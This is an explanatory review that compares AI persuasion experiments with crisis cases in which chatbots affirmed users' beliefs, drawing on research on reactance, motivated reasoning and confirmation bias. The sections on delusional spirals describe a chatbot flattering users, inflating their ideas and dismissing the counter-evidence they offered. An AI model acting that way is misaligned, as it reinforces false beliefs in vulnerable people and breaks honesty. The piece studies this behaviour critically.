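# AI persuasion against people's beliefs and chatbot validation of beliefs users bring: which shows more influence?

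## The two settings and how to measure influence in them

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to write plausible replies to what users type. Conversations with chatbots can change what people believe, and the evidence comes from two separate sources. Social scientists run experiments in which an AI tries to persuade paid volunteers to adopt a political position. Journalists, lawyers and psychiatrists have documented crisis cases: suicides, acts of self-harm or violence, and psychotic or delusional episodes in which chatbot use allegedly played a part.

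In most experiments the researcher picks the position and many participants start out against it, whereas in most crisis cases the user brought the belief or wish and the chatbot affirmed it. The affirming chatbot may well have the greater influence, because people tend to resist arguments against their views and welcome support for them. But "greater influence" can mean several things, and the experiments and the crisis cases do not measure the same one.

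### A persuasion experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments on 76,977 UK adults, using a procedure typical of the field. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant was randomly assigned one political issue, rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100, and wrote down their reasons. They then had a text conversation with an AI instructed to argue for a particular position (the assigned stance), whatever the participant thought of it. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Afterwards they rated the same statements again.

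A control group also gave ratings but had no persuasive conversation. People's answers drift between ratings for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as thinking the question over or placing the slider differently, so one participant's before-and-after change is weak evidence that the AI persuaded them. The researchers instead measure the treatment effect, which is the difference between the average final rating in the group that talked to the AI and the average final rating in the control group. Because participants are assigned to groups at random, with enough participants the AI conversation is the only systematic explanation for a gap between the groups.

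*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used the same design to compare AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The median conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. The control group also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral topic, so the comparison removes any effect of simply chatting with an AI.

### A crisis conversation

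The crisis conversations took place outside experiments, and their records are less complete. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained logs, totaling 391,562 messages, from 19 users who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Where the model is known, it was mostly GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

Typically, the user floats an idea, say about physics or about whether the chatbot is conscious. The chatbot restates it in grander words, praises it and says it could matter a great deal. The user builds on the grander version, and the chatbot affirms that too. One user mentioned a conversation about whether an AI's inability to feel stillness could rule out sentience, and the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy." Another user came to believe that they had invented faster-than-light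 travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. The longest conversation in the logs has more than 5,000 messages, and some users continued across hundreds of conversations. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which confidence in a false belief keeps rising.

Nobody rated these users' beliefs at the start, and there is no control group. Researchers received the logs because something had gone wrong, so they cannot use them to estimate how often such conversations end badly. A more serious problem for establishing causation is that some of these people might have developed the same delusions anyway. Radio and television have long supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them.

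*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially the same logs. The decisive experiment would have to vary how a chatbot behaves towards someone sliding into delusion, which the paper notes would be unethical, so it relies on the timing of messages instead. It looks at whether a chatbot's delusional messages help to predict the user's later ones, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. We would expect this pattern if the chatbot had influenced the user, but a third factor, such as a worsening illness, could also produce it.

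### Agreement is one question and direction is another

Whether the AI agrees with what the user already thinks is a separate question from who chose the position the conversation pushes toward. Saying that the experiments argue against people while chatbots in crisis cases agree with them conflates the two.

In an experiment, the researcher chooses the stance the AI argues for, and that stance doesn't necessarily oppose the participant's view. For their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues drew up a politically balanced set of 707 issues, and for the opening round they picked stances with moderate public support. Some participants will think such a stance is wrong, and others will think it is obviously right. The same AI with the same instructions therefore gives opponents a counter-attitudinal message, which argues against what they believe, and supporters a pro-attitudinal message,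 which backs what they already believe or lean towards.

The headline average combines participants who disagreed at the start with those who did not. In the 2025 experiments, the average was 9.4 percentage points overall and 15.2 among those who had disagreed, so everyone else must have moved by less than 9.4. Part of that gap may be a ceiling effect, since someone who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can gain only five points. The experiments are therefore only partly counter-attitudinal, to a degree that varies with the issue and the sample.

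In the crisis conversations, the user usually introduces a belief, plan or interpretation and the chatbot takes it up. But Moore and colleagues' summaries of their 19 logs contain exceptions. One user came to believe in a way of seeing into the future based on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics. Another asked for mind-blowing insights and got a new physics "framework" from the chatbot, which the user then helped to develop. In a third log, the user presented articles and accounts from personal contacts as evidence against the story of an awakening AI, and the chatbot dismissed them. That exchange looks much like a persuasion experiment, because the chatbot was arguing against the user's doubts.

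The direction of influence can also change within one conversation. Mehta and colleagues split influence into four routes: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each party's earlier messages to its own later ones. An idea the user introduced at the start may keep recurring a hundred messages later mainly because the chatbot's own replies repeat it so often.

### Reactance, resistance, bias and sycophancy

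Psychologists have different names for resisting pressure and resisting disagreement, and it helps to keep the names apart for the same reason.

Reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that a message seems to threaten, and it shows as anger and counter-arguing. One such freedom is making up one's own mind, and *When Visual Communication Backfires*, a study of climate appeals in Switzerland, treats attempted persuasion itself as a threat to it. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, add that even a message in line with the recipient's beliefs can feel like such a threat. In bad cases the message backfires, moving the recipient's beliefs away from the position it argues for.

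Motivated resistance means scrutinizing evidence more harshly, or rejecting it outright, because it conflicts with a belief one wants to keep. Fransen and colleagues, who use the term somewhat more widely, distinguish it from a mere lack of attitude change. A badly written message can also fail to change people's minds without anyone resisting it.

A participant who already favours the assigned stance has no reason to disagree, but may still resent being pushed. When a chatbot praises a user's own idea, the user has little reason to disagree or feel pushed.

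*The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, following the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, defines confirmation bias as the tendency to seek, interpret, favour and recall information that supports what one already believes. The definition in *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture* also covers tentatively held hypotheses. This matters for the crisis cases, where a user may begin with only a hunch.

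Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user when the facts do not warrant it. Moore and colleagues look for six kinds of message, in which the chatbot restates what the user said, affirms it, dismisses counter-evidence, says that other people admire the user, attributes grand significance to the user's ideas, or claims to understand the user as nobody else does. Good listeners also restate what people say, so not every message identified this way is sycophantic in the strict sense.

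### What "strongest influence" could mean

Persuasion researchers usually measure influence by the average shift in opinion compared with no AI conversation. This measure suits people worried about elections, where small shifts in many people add up. But it is little guide to how much any one person moved, since an average of nine points could come from everyone moving nine points or from one participant in ten moving ninety and the rest not moving.

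Someone worried about delusions will care more about certainty and extremity. Extremity is how far an attitude lies from the middle of the scale, and certainty is how sure the person is of it. They often go together, but a person can hold a mild opinion with complete confidence, and a 0-to-100 agreement rating measures only extremity. Mehta and colleagues note that delusional beliefs are fairly common in the general population, and that the clinically serious ones differ in how much they preoccupy and distress the person and how strongly the person believes them. A conversation could do great harm by strengthening an odd belief in people who already hold it, even if the number of people who hold it stays the same.

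Influence can also mean the change in the chance of a serious act, such as a suicide attempt or an assault. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured attitudes alongside real petition signatures and donations, and found no correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. Attitudes moved mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while action rose mostly among those who did. Signing a petition takes almost no effort, and Hackenburg and colleagues concede that their measures generally demand little of people. It would be rash to assume the result holds for suicide or violence, but it is a reason not to treat opinion change as a stand-in for action.

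Serious acts are also rare, so they barely change an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that long conversations with an affirming chatbot raise the yearly chance of some violent act from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. An experiment with 10,000 participants would most likely record no such act in either group, but that rise of 0.002 percentage points would mean 2,000 additional acts a year among 100 million users.

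### Percentage points and log-odds

Even after we decide what to measure, the choice of scale can reverse which setting shows more influence. Suppose an opponent of some claim talks to an AI that argues for it and ends up 35% confident that the claim is true, but would have been 22% confident without the AI. Suppose also that a believer talks to a chatbot that agrees and ends up 97% confident, but would have been 90% confident without the chatbot.

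| Invented person | Belief without the AI | Belief with the AI | Change in points | Odds without and with | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 22% | 35% | 13 | 0.28 and 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Believer | 90% | 97% | 7 | 9.0 and 32.3 | 1.28 |

The AI had almost twice as much effect on the opponent as on the believer when measured in percentage points, but the reverse was true in log-odds.

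The odds of a belief are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, *p*/(1 − *p*). At 90% they are 9 to 1, and at 97% a little over 32 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above, and they grow without limit as belief approaches certainty. Each change in log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so a rise of 0.65 multiplies them by about 1.9 and a rise of 1.28 by about 3.6.

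The log-odds scale is useful because of Bayes's theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in light of evidence. By that rule, the same evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the person's starting belief, so it adds the same amount on the log-odds scale. In percentage points, it moves people a lot near 50% and hardly at all near 0% or 100%. The push the opponent received would have moved the believer only from 90% to about 94.5%, and the push the believer received would have moved the opponent from 22% to about 50%. The believer's doubt fell from 10% to 3%, a loss of more than two-thirds, while the opponent's doubt fell by only a sixth.

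Which scale is better depends on the question. Points suit a count of votes or the average opinion of a population, while log-odds better reflect whether a believer still has enough doubt for a friend or a doctor to persuade them.

Log-odds magnify small errors near the ends of the scale, though. A slip of the slider from 97 to 98 changes the log-odds by 0.42, roughly ten times as much as a slip from 35 to 36, and at 100 the log-odds are infinite. Also, most experiments ask people how much they agree with a claim, and someone who agrees "90 out of 100" that taxes should rise has not stated a 90% probability of anything.

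The two literatures use different scales. The persuasion experiments mostly report attitude effects in percentage points. Mehta and colleagues use log-odds, where an influence of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1.65, an influence of 1 by 2.72 and an influence of 2 by 7.39. These are the odds that a given message endorses a delusion, so they measure what somebody typed and only indirectly how firmly they believed it. We can't say whether a nine-point shift in agreement is bigger than a log-odds influence of 0.38 without converting both to the same quantity. That conversion would require data on beliefs, which nobody recorded for the chat logs.

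## How people resist messages that oppose their views

An AI that argues against people's beliefs is at a disadvantage only if people resist such arguments strongly enough to make them less persuasive. Psychologists have two main explanations for why people might resist. People resent pressure (reactance), and they don't want to accept unwelcome conclusions (motivated resistance). Good evidence supports reactance, although its average effect on persuasion looks small. Motivated resistance is more contested. People do judge unwelcome evidence harshly, but in most experiments with a control group, that evidence still shifts their views slightly in its direction.

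### How reactance works

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966, and *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) describes it in four steps.

Reactance starts with a freedom, which Brehm defined as a belief about how one may act. The freedom can concern an opinion or emotion as well as an action, but the person must know about it and feel able to use it. For example, a vaccine mandate doesn't threaten the freedom of someone who has never thought of vaccination as optional.

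The next step is a threat, which is anything that makes the freedom harder to exercise. Threats range from an outright ban, which removes the freedom, to a lecture, which only puts pressure on it. Even kindness can be a threat. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of feeling pressure to return a favour.

The threat arouses reactance, which is stronger when the freedom matters more to the person and when the threat is more severe.

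Finally, the person tries to restore the freedom. The most direct way is to do the forbidden thing. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which underage college students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People can also watch their friends do the forbidden thing, come to like it more, deny that there is a problem, or insult whoever threatened the freedom. Only some of these responses would show up in an opinion rating. For example, a participant who decides that the AI is stupid has restored some freedom without necessarily changing their view of the topic.

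### Measuring reactance

For decades nobody measured reactance directly. Brehm thought it impossible, so researchers inferred reactance from its supposed effects. They could blame reactance when a message failed, which made the explanation hard to disprove.

Dillard and Shen (2005) ran two experiments to find out what reactance consists of. One urged students to floss and the other urged them to drink less, each using a more threatening and a less threatening version of the message. They compared four models of reactance: counter-arguing alone, anger alone, both with separate effects, and both so intertwined that their effects can't be separated. The last model fit best, and a combined index of anger and negative thoughts accounted for the whole effect of the threat on students' attitudes and intentions.

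To measure anger, researchers ask participants to rate from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them. To measure negative thoughts, they ask participants to write down what they thought while reading. Trained coders then discard statements of feeling and irrelevant remarks, and count the critical thoughts that remain. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants, Stephen Rains also found that the intertwined model fit best.

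Rains's result supports a definition of reactance. To estimate how much persuasion reactance prevents, we can use *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis of 33 studies. Language that threatened people's freedom raised anger, with a correlation of .21, and anger went with less persuasion, at −.23. (Correlations run from −1 to 1.) If threatening language reduced persuasion only by making people angry, we could multiply the two to get a correlation of about −.05 between threatening language and persuasion, which is tiny. Even that may overstate the effect, because people who disagreed from the start would probably be both angrier and harder to persuade.

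But the average may hide large differences between people. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, pooled health studies with 10,658 participants and found that results generally fit the theory but varied widely, partly with age and gender. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory instead of voluntary provoked more reactance, but only among people who generally tend to see threats to their freedom.

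### Pressure and disagreement

The best-studied trigger of resistance is controlling language. Researchers compare messages full of words like "must" and "should" with milder versions that use "perhaps" or "maybe". In a 1991 experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, forceful anti-drinking messages increased college students' drinking more than mild ones did.

Visible intent to persuade can also trigger reactance. Reynolds-Tylus describes an experiment in which students watched either a drama or a non-narrative programme about the consequences of an unplanned teenage pregnancy. Students who watched the drama saw less intent to persuade. Those who saw more intent felt more reactance, and those who felt more reactance had weaker intentions to practise safer sex, both straight afterwards and two weeks later.

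Giving people a choice seems to make a message feel less threatening. In one experiment, students who read about two ways to protect themselves from skin cancer felt less threatened than students who read about one. Ending a message by telling people that the decision is theirs reduced the sense of threat in some studies, but not in a study of radio advertisements for organ donation.

None of these triggers requires the recipient to disagree with the message, and people can disagree with an article without feeling that its author is trying to decide for them. Readers can also be annoyed by bad grammar or an ugly font. Researchers therefore recommend checking that participants felt their freedom was threatened before calling their anger reactance. The usual questionnaire includes statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me."

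Disagreement and pressure often go together. In the two experiments in *When Visual Communication Backfires* (240 and 259 participants), conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by the pro-environmental appeals, whatever images the appeals used. Perhaps the same words feel pushier when we disagree with them, or perhaps the conservatives saw environmental policies as real limits on their freedom and were reacting to the policies as well as the wording.

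### Judging unwelcome evidence

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) traces much of the research on motivated resistance to one experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). Lord and colleagues chose 48 Stanford undergraduates with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. The students saw each study's results first, then its methods and some criticisms of them. They rated how well each study was done and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8, and reported how much their views had changed.

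Lord and colleagues had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence on whether it deters murder. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 1.4 for convincingness on average and the anti-deterrence study −1.8, while opponents rated them −2.1 and 0.1. The researchers called this biased assimilation, in which people accept evidence that fits their views and find fault with evidence that doesn't. By the end, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

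The students were less resistant at first. In the original figures, which Guess and Coppock reprint in an appendix, both groups reported moving toward each study's findings after seeing only the results. Opponents said the pro-deterrence results had moved them 0.4 points in favour of the death penalty. After also reading the methods and criticisms, they said the same study had moved them 0.9 points against it. The students seem to have first accepted the results, then used the criticisms to reject the unwelcome ones.

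The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge reported similar biases in 2006, in two experiments on affirmative action and gun control. Participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger and worked harder to refute arguments against it. When they could choose what to read, they also preferred sources on their own side. Taber and Lodge attribute these biases to stored feelings about political topics, which an unwelcome argument triggers before any conscious thought. The person then searches memory for reasons that justify the feeling, and may find enough to end up more convinced than before.

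### Disliking a message and being unmoved by it

Lord and colleagues' experiment is limited as evidence that people became more extreme, because the researchers asked students how much their views had changed instead of comparing ratings from before and after. People sometimes misjudge such changes. A supporter who has just spent an hour defending the death penalty may sincerely report feeling more strongly about it even if their view has not changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found the same polarization in self-reported change on capital punishment, but according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared before-and-after ratings has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, conclude that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent.

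The bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. Every student read both studies, so we can't tell how either study affected their views.

Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online with 686 people, but randomly varied how many reports each person read on each side. Among the 118 people who read one report on each side, as in 1979, supporters again said they had moved in favour of the death penalty (by 2.6 points) and opponents again said they had moved against it (by 3.1 points). But when Guess and Coppock compared the randomly assigned groups, people who had read more evidence for one side generally ended up closer to that side, whatever they had thought at the start. Self-reported change followed the same pattern.

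People can dislike a message, or think a study was badly done, and still be influenced by it. Opponents in the mixed group gave the pro-deterrence report −1.5 for convincingness. Yet among liberals, who on average opposed the death penalty, each pro-deterrence report raised belief in deterrence by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale. Among conservatives, each anti-deterrence report lowered it by 0.50 points. We therefore need a control group, not just participants' ratings of an argument, to learn whether it changed their beliefs.

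### The search for backfire

The strongest version of motivated resistance predicts backfire, in which evidence against a belief strengthens it. In 1944, Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues mentioned in passing that some voters who resented what they read or heard had moved in the opposite direction. The idea became famous in 2010, when Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that corrections of false claims had backfired. They had put the corrections in made-up news stories, some on whether Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction and others on stem cell funding.

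Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then ran 36 versions of Nyhan and Reifler's design on a range of issues and found backfire in only one. Evidence that corrections can backfire on intentions has held up better. In 2014 Nyhan and colleagues found that correcting a misperception about vaccines reduced the intention to vaccinate among people already averse to it, and Nyhan and Reifler replicated this in 2015. Because this result concerns intentions, it is compatible with corrections usually improving factual beliefs.

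Guess and Coppock looked for backfire in three large experiments, and were careful about what an average can show. Write *Y*(against) for the attitude a person would express after seeing evidence against a policy, and *Y*(control) for the attitude the same person would express without it. The evidence backfires on that person if

*Y*(against) − *Y*(control) > 0.

Nobody can observe the same person's view both with and without exposure to the evidence, so Guess and Coppock compared group averages, focusing on people whose views the evidence contradicted. If such a group moves away from the evidence on average, the evidence must have backfired on some of its members, but an average move toward the evidence could still conceal a minority who moved away.

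The first experiment surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, soon after the mass shooting in Orlando, when gun control was highly contentious. Some participants saw an invented study linking strict gun laws to fewer gun deaths and injuries, some saw one with the opposite finding, and a control group saw neither. Stricter laws had the support of 69% of the control group, 72% of those who saw the favourable study and 62% of those who saw the unfavourable one. There was a hint of backfire in one subgroup, people who thought gun control unimportant, but they should have had the least reason to defend their views. The effect also disappeared once Guess and Coppock corrected for the number of comparisons.

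The second experiment showed 1,169 people videos for or against raising the US federal minimum wage. *Errata*, a list of corrections to the published article, has the right figures for support for a raise on a seven-point scale, adjusted for differences between participants:

| View before the videos | Effect of videos for a raise | Effect of videos against a raise |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | +0.77 | −0.13 |
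| In the middle | +0.55 | −0.66 |
| In favour | +0.35 | −0.48 |

Every group moved in the direction of the videos, although the −0.13 could easily be chance. Opponents and supporters both moved more when the videos contradicted them than when they agreed with them. This is the reverse of what strong motivated resistance predicts, but it doesn't show that people are especially open to opposing arguments. Supporters who heard no arguments already averaged more than 6 out of 7, so they had little room to rise. Opponents averaged about 3 and had more room to fall, but they may have already heard the case against a raise.

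### Moving in parallel

Coppock generalized these findings in his 2022 book *Persuasion in Parallel*, arguing that people on opposing sides of an issue tend to move in the same direction by similar amounts when they receive the same information. The two sides remain about as far apart as before, which may be why each thinks the other never listens.

Guess and Coppock's experiments give stronger evidence that people on both sides of an issue move in the same direction than that they move by similar amounts. When the researchers asked what the minimum wage should be in dollars, videos for a raise increased Democrats' answers by $1.51 and Republicans' by $0.80. Videos against a raise reduced Democrats' answers by $1.38 and Republicans' by $1.05. The gap was wider on the death penalty. According to *Errata*, replacing two reports against the death penalty with two reports for it would move supporters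 by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale and opponents by 0.23.

Guess and Coppock also used a statistical model to estimate the effect on each participant. It estimated that evidence for a position moved 93% of people towards that position, and a rerun for *Errata* gave a figure between 97.7% and 99.6%. Such a model bases each person's estimate partly on the responses of similar people, so it could miss a few who react unusually.

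These experiments put little pressure on participants, since a graph from unknown researchers is not a demand to think a certain way. The lack of backfire is therefore compatible with the 1991 result that forceful messages made students drink more. But the experiments are evidence against the idea that contradiction alone usually makes people hold their views more strongly.

### What defenders of motivated reasoning can reply

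Motivated resistance doesn't have to produce backfire. If the evidence warranted a shift of five points and a partisan moved two, the partisan resisted, even though a researcher would record movement in the right direction. Guess and Coppock accept that the main theories of motivated reasoning allow for backfire without requiring it. The failed replications therefore don't refute these theories, but the theories are also harder to test, since we rarely know how far the evidence should have moved anyone.

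Defenders can also argue that Guess and Coppock tested the wrong kind of message. Dan Kahan's theory of cultural cognition holds that people reject facts to protect their standing in a group, which can make sense for them. One voter's opinion on climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but the voter may lose friends over it. Few people would lose friends over a graph in a survey. Party endorsements are a better test of this idea, and Guess and Coppock say that their findings don't cover endorsements. Other researchers have found that these can move the two parties' supporters in opposite directions.

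Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that people can polarize even when they evaluate evidence without bias, because what the evidence means to them depends on their other beliefs. Suppose you are 60% confident that a company is hiding a defect in its product, and you think it would loudly deny this 90% of the time if it were guilty and 60% of the time if it were innocent. A loud denial then multiplies your odds of guilt by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises your confidence from 60% to about 69%. The denial has backfired, though you followed Bayes's theorem exactly. People who distrust AI companies could react to a chatbot the same way, so even a clear backfire in an AI experiment wouldn't show that the participants were reasoning badly.

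### Predictions for AI

If motivated resistance is strong, an AI that argues for a policy should move opponents less than it moves people in the middle, and it might push some opponents further against the policy. If resistance is weak, the two groups should move by similar amounts. Supporters are a poor comparison group because they already agree and have little room to move further.

Reactance depends on how the AI argues, so it leads to a different prediction. An AI that tells people what they must believe should do worse than one that offers reasons and leaves the decision to them, and this should hold to some extent even among people who already agree. Telling participants that the AI is trying to persuade them should also weaken its effect. But an AI can answer objections that a leaflet would leave unanswered, so counter-arguing may protect people less in a conversation. Lazarsfeld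 and colleagues thought personal contact was less likely to boomerang than media messages, though they were writing about human contact.

When a chatbot goes along with a user's own plan and a relative tells the user to stop, the relative, rather than the chatbot, threatens the user's freedom. By Brehm's account, the user may then think less of the relative and find the plan more attractive.

Dislike of a message matters much more when people are free to leave. Participants in an experiment may sit through an argument they would avoid at home, where they also tend to choose sources they agree with, a habit called selective exposure. Suppose, hypothetically, that an opposing AI moves everyone who hears it out by ten points, but only one opponent in ten does so. An experiment that paid opponents to stay would record a ten-point shift, while the average shift among opponents who were free to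 leave would be one point. A chatbot that agreed with its users and moved them three points further in the direction they already leaned would have three times that average effect if they all stayed.

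## How people strengthen beliefs they already hold

People resist opposing arguments. They also look for support for what they already believe and accept it readily, which should make an agreeing chatbot more influential. But people can also become more certain without anyone's help, and the chatbot's influence could be smaller because it doesn't include certainty that users would have reached alone.

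People can show confirmation bias even when they have no stake in the answer, because the way they test their own hunches can mislead them.

### Testing a hunch with number triples

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down their own triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. Those who got it wrong could continue, for up to 45 minutes in total.

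The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. The most common first guess was much narrower: numbers that go up by two. One 19-year-old student's attempt went like this:

| Triples she tried | Did they fit? | Rule she then announced |
|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12, 14 16 18, 20 22 24, 1 3 5 | All did | Add two each time (wrong) |
| 2 6 10, 1 50 99 | Both did | The middle number is the average of the other two (wrong) |
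| 3 10 17, 0 3 6 | Both did | Neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount (wrong) |
| 12 8 4 | No | Add the same number each time (wrong) |
| 1 4 9 | Yes | Any three numbers in order of magnitude (right) |

Her first four triples all went up by two. Any such triple is also in increasing order, so she could have tried a hundred more without learning that her rule was too narrow. She needed a triple that broke her own rule but fitted the real one, such as 1, 4, 9, which she eventually tried.

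Only six students got the rule right the first time. They had tried an average of eight triples before answering, while the 22 whose first answer was wrong had averaged fewer than four. Wason didn't measure confidence, but he had told the students to wait until they felt sure, and many were surprised to hear that they were wrong.

Being told that their rule was wrong helped students, and ten of the 22 got it right at their next announcement. But in more than half of cases, the first triple they tried after a rejection still fitted the rejected rule, and a few students announced the same rule again in different words. Wason compares this to blaming a failed spell on its pronunciation. He adds that in real life, usually no experimenter tells people that their rule is wrong.

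### When it makes sense to look for a yes

The students may not have been trying to protect their guesses. Klayman and Ha (1987) argue in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that people use a general-purpose positive test strategy, checking a hypothesis by examining cases where it predicts a yes. Such a test can still prove the hypothesis wrong. If the real rule had been "three even numbers", a student who thought it was "add two each time" would have found her mistake as soon as she tried 1, 3, 5.

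Klayman and Ha work out when positive tests are more likely than negative ones to expose a mistake. Suppose we want to predict which people have a disease. Let *t* be the proportion of people who have it and *h* the proportion our hypothesis picks out. Let *z*⁺ be the chance that someone the hypothesis picks out is healthy, and *z*⁻ the chance that someone it leaves out is ill. A positive test exposes a mistake with probability *z*⁺, and a negative test does so with probability *z*⁻. The two are related by

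*z*⁺ = 1 − *t*/*h* + *z*⁻(1 − *h*)/*h*.

If the hypothesis picks out about the right number of people, then *t* = *h* and the equation reduces to

*z*⁺ = *z*⁻(1 − *t*)/*t*.

Positive tests are then more informative whenever fewer than half of people have the disease. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 are ill, and our hypothesis picks out 100 people, of whom 60 are ill. If we examine someone it picks out, we have a 40% chance of finding a mistake. If we examine someone it leaves out, the chance is 40 in 9,900, or about 0.4%.

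The strategy fails on the 2-4-6 task because "add two" picks out far fewer triples than the real rule does, which makes *z*⁺ zero. In a 1980 experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, researchers called increasing triples DAX and all others MED, instead of saying whether a triple fit the rule. Participants then looked for a rule for each label and succeeded much more often, although they still relied on positive tests.

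Positive testing also works only if the answer doesn't depend on what the tester hopes. A patient is ill or healthy whatever the doctor's theory, but when someone asks a sycophantic chatbot whether a new example supports their theory, the theory can hardly fail the test. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that examples chosen to fit a person's hypothesis can make even someone with no confirmation bias more certain without bringing them any closer to the truth.

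### Choosing what to read

In a typical experiment on selective exposure, participants state an opinion or make a decision, then choose what to read from a list of titles, half of which support their position. In a 1961 study, mothers said whether genes or environment mattered more to a child's development. They could then hear a speech for either side, and overwhelmingly chose the one they agreed with.

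Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled 300 results from this literature and found that people moderately preferred information that supported their views. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations (*d* = 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.39). *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* translates this into 1.92 supporting pieces of information for every opposing one, which would mean that about a third of what people chose still opposed their views. For political issues, Frimer (2017) puts the effect at 0.46.

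The preference for information that supports existing beliefs depended heavily on the situation. It was 0.51 when the issue touched people's values and 0.24 when it didn't. It reversed to −0.39 when opposing information was more useful, such as when someone was preparing for a debate. A user preparing to pitch a business plan to investors may therefore welcome a chatbot's objections.

People who were confident in their views showed a weaker preference for supporting information (0.23) than people who were not (0.45). Hart and colleagues had expected this, since people who doubt they can answer a challenge have more reason to avoid one. If the same is true of chatbots, agreement should appeal most to people who are unsure of their beliefs, who also have the most room to become more certain.

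People might also tire of agreement. The preference was 0.16 among those who had just received support and 0.38 among those who had received neither support nor a challenge. But this difference disappeared in the studies that varied prior support directly, so it may reflect other differences between studies.

Most of these participants were university students in laboratories, and half of the results date from 1981 or earlier. They chose among existing articles, whereas a chatbot can write new support for whatever the user says. Users may also get this support without having to choose it. An influential 1965 review by Jonathan Freedman and David Sears found little sign in laboratory experiments that people preferred supportive information, but concluded that they encountered more of it in daily life because most of the information around them supported their views. A chatbot that agrees by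 default would likewise expose users to supportive information they hadn't looked for.

### Accepting a welcome argument

People examine an argument less closely if they like its conclusion. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, surveyed students' opinions, and four to six weeks later had 54 of them read a short argument for each side of seven issues while a computer timed their reading. One argued for abolishing the death penalty because courts might condemn innocent people. The students rated how well each conclusion followed from its premise, and were told to ignore whether they agreed with the conclusion.

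On five of the seven issues, students with firm views took longer to read the argument they disagreed with and rated it about half as strong as the one they agreed with. On the other two issues (death sentences for minors and blood alcohol checks), the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

The students then had three minutes to write their thoughts about one conclusion on each issue. Those who disagreed with a conclusion mostly wrote objections, often two or three times as many as supporting thoughts. Those who agreed tended to write more support than objections, but by a much smaller margin. People therefore seem to work harder at attacking unwelcome arguments than at supporting welcome ones. In a second experiment, the differences in reading time and ratings were largest among people with strong feelings about the issue.

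Edwards and Smith suggest that it may be sensible to check arguments more closely when their conclusions seem improbable, because finding a flaw takes work and these arguments are more likely to have one. But the same habit makes people less likely to catch flawed arguments for a mistaken belief they already hold. If someone already thinks they have invented faster-than-light travel, a chatbot's next argument for the invention will seem plausible and not worth checking.

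However, an argument that people accept with little scrutiny may barely change their beliefs, because they may have heard it many times before. Conversely, Guess and Coppock found that people can rate evidence poorly and still shift their views towards it.

### Becoming more certain without new evidence

The psychologist Elliot Aronson argued in 1999 that people who persuade themselves often change more, and for longer, than people persuaded by someone else. They believe the motive came from within, so they have no outside pressure to resist. In a 1994 experiment, Jeff Stone, Aronson and colleagues had students record a speech in favour of using condoms, which most of them already supported. Some also recalled times when they had failed to use one. When the students later had a chance to buy condoms, 83% of those who had done both bought some, compared with half or fewer in each of the other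 groups.

Most of the students there already held the belief, so the change was in their behaviour. Giving the speech was not enough to change it, because the students also had to notice that they weren't living up to the belief. A chatbot that only praises its user would not point this out.

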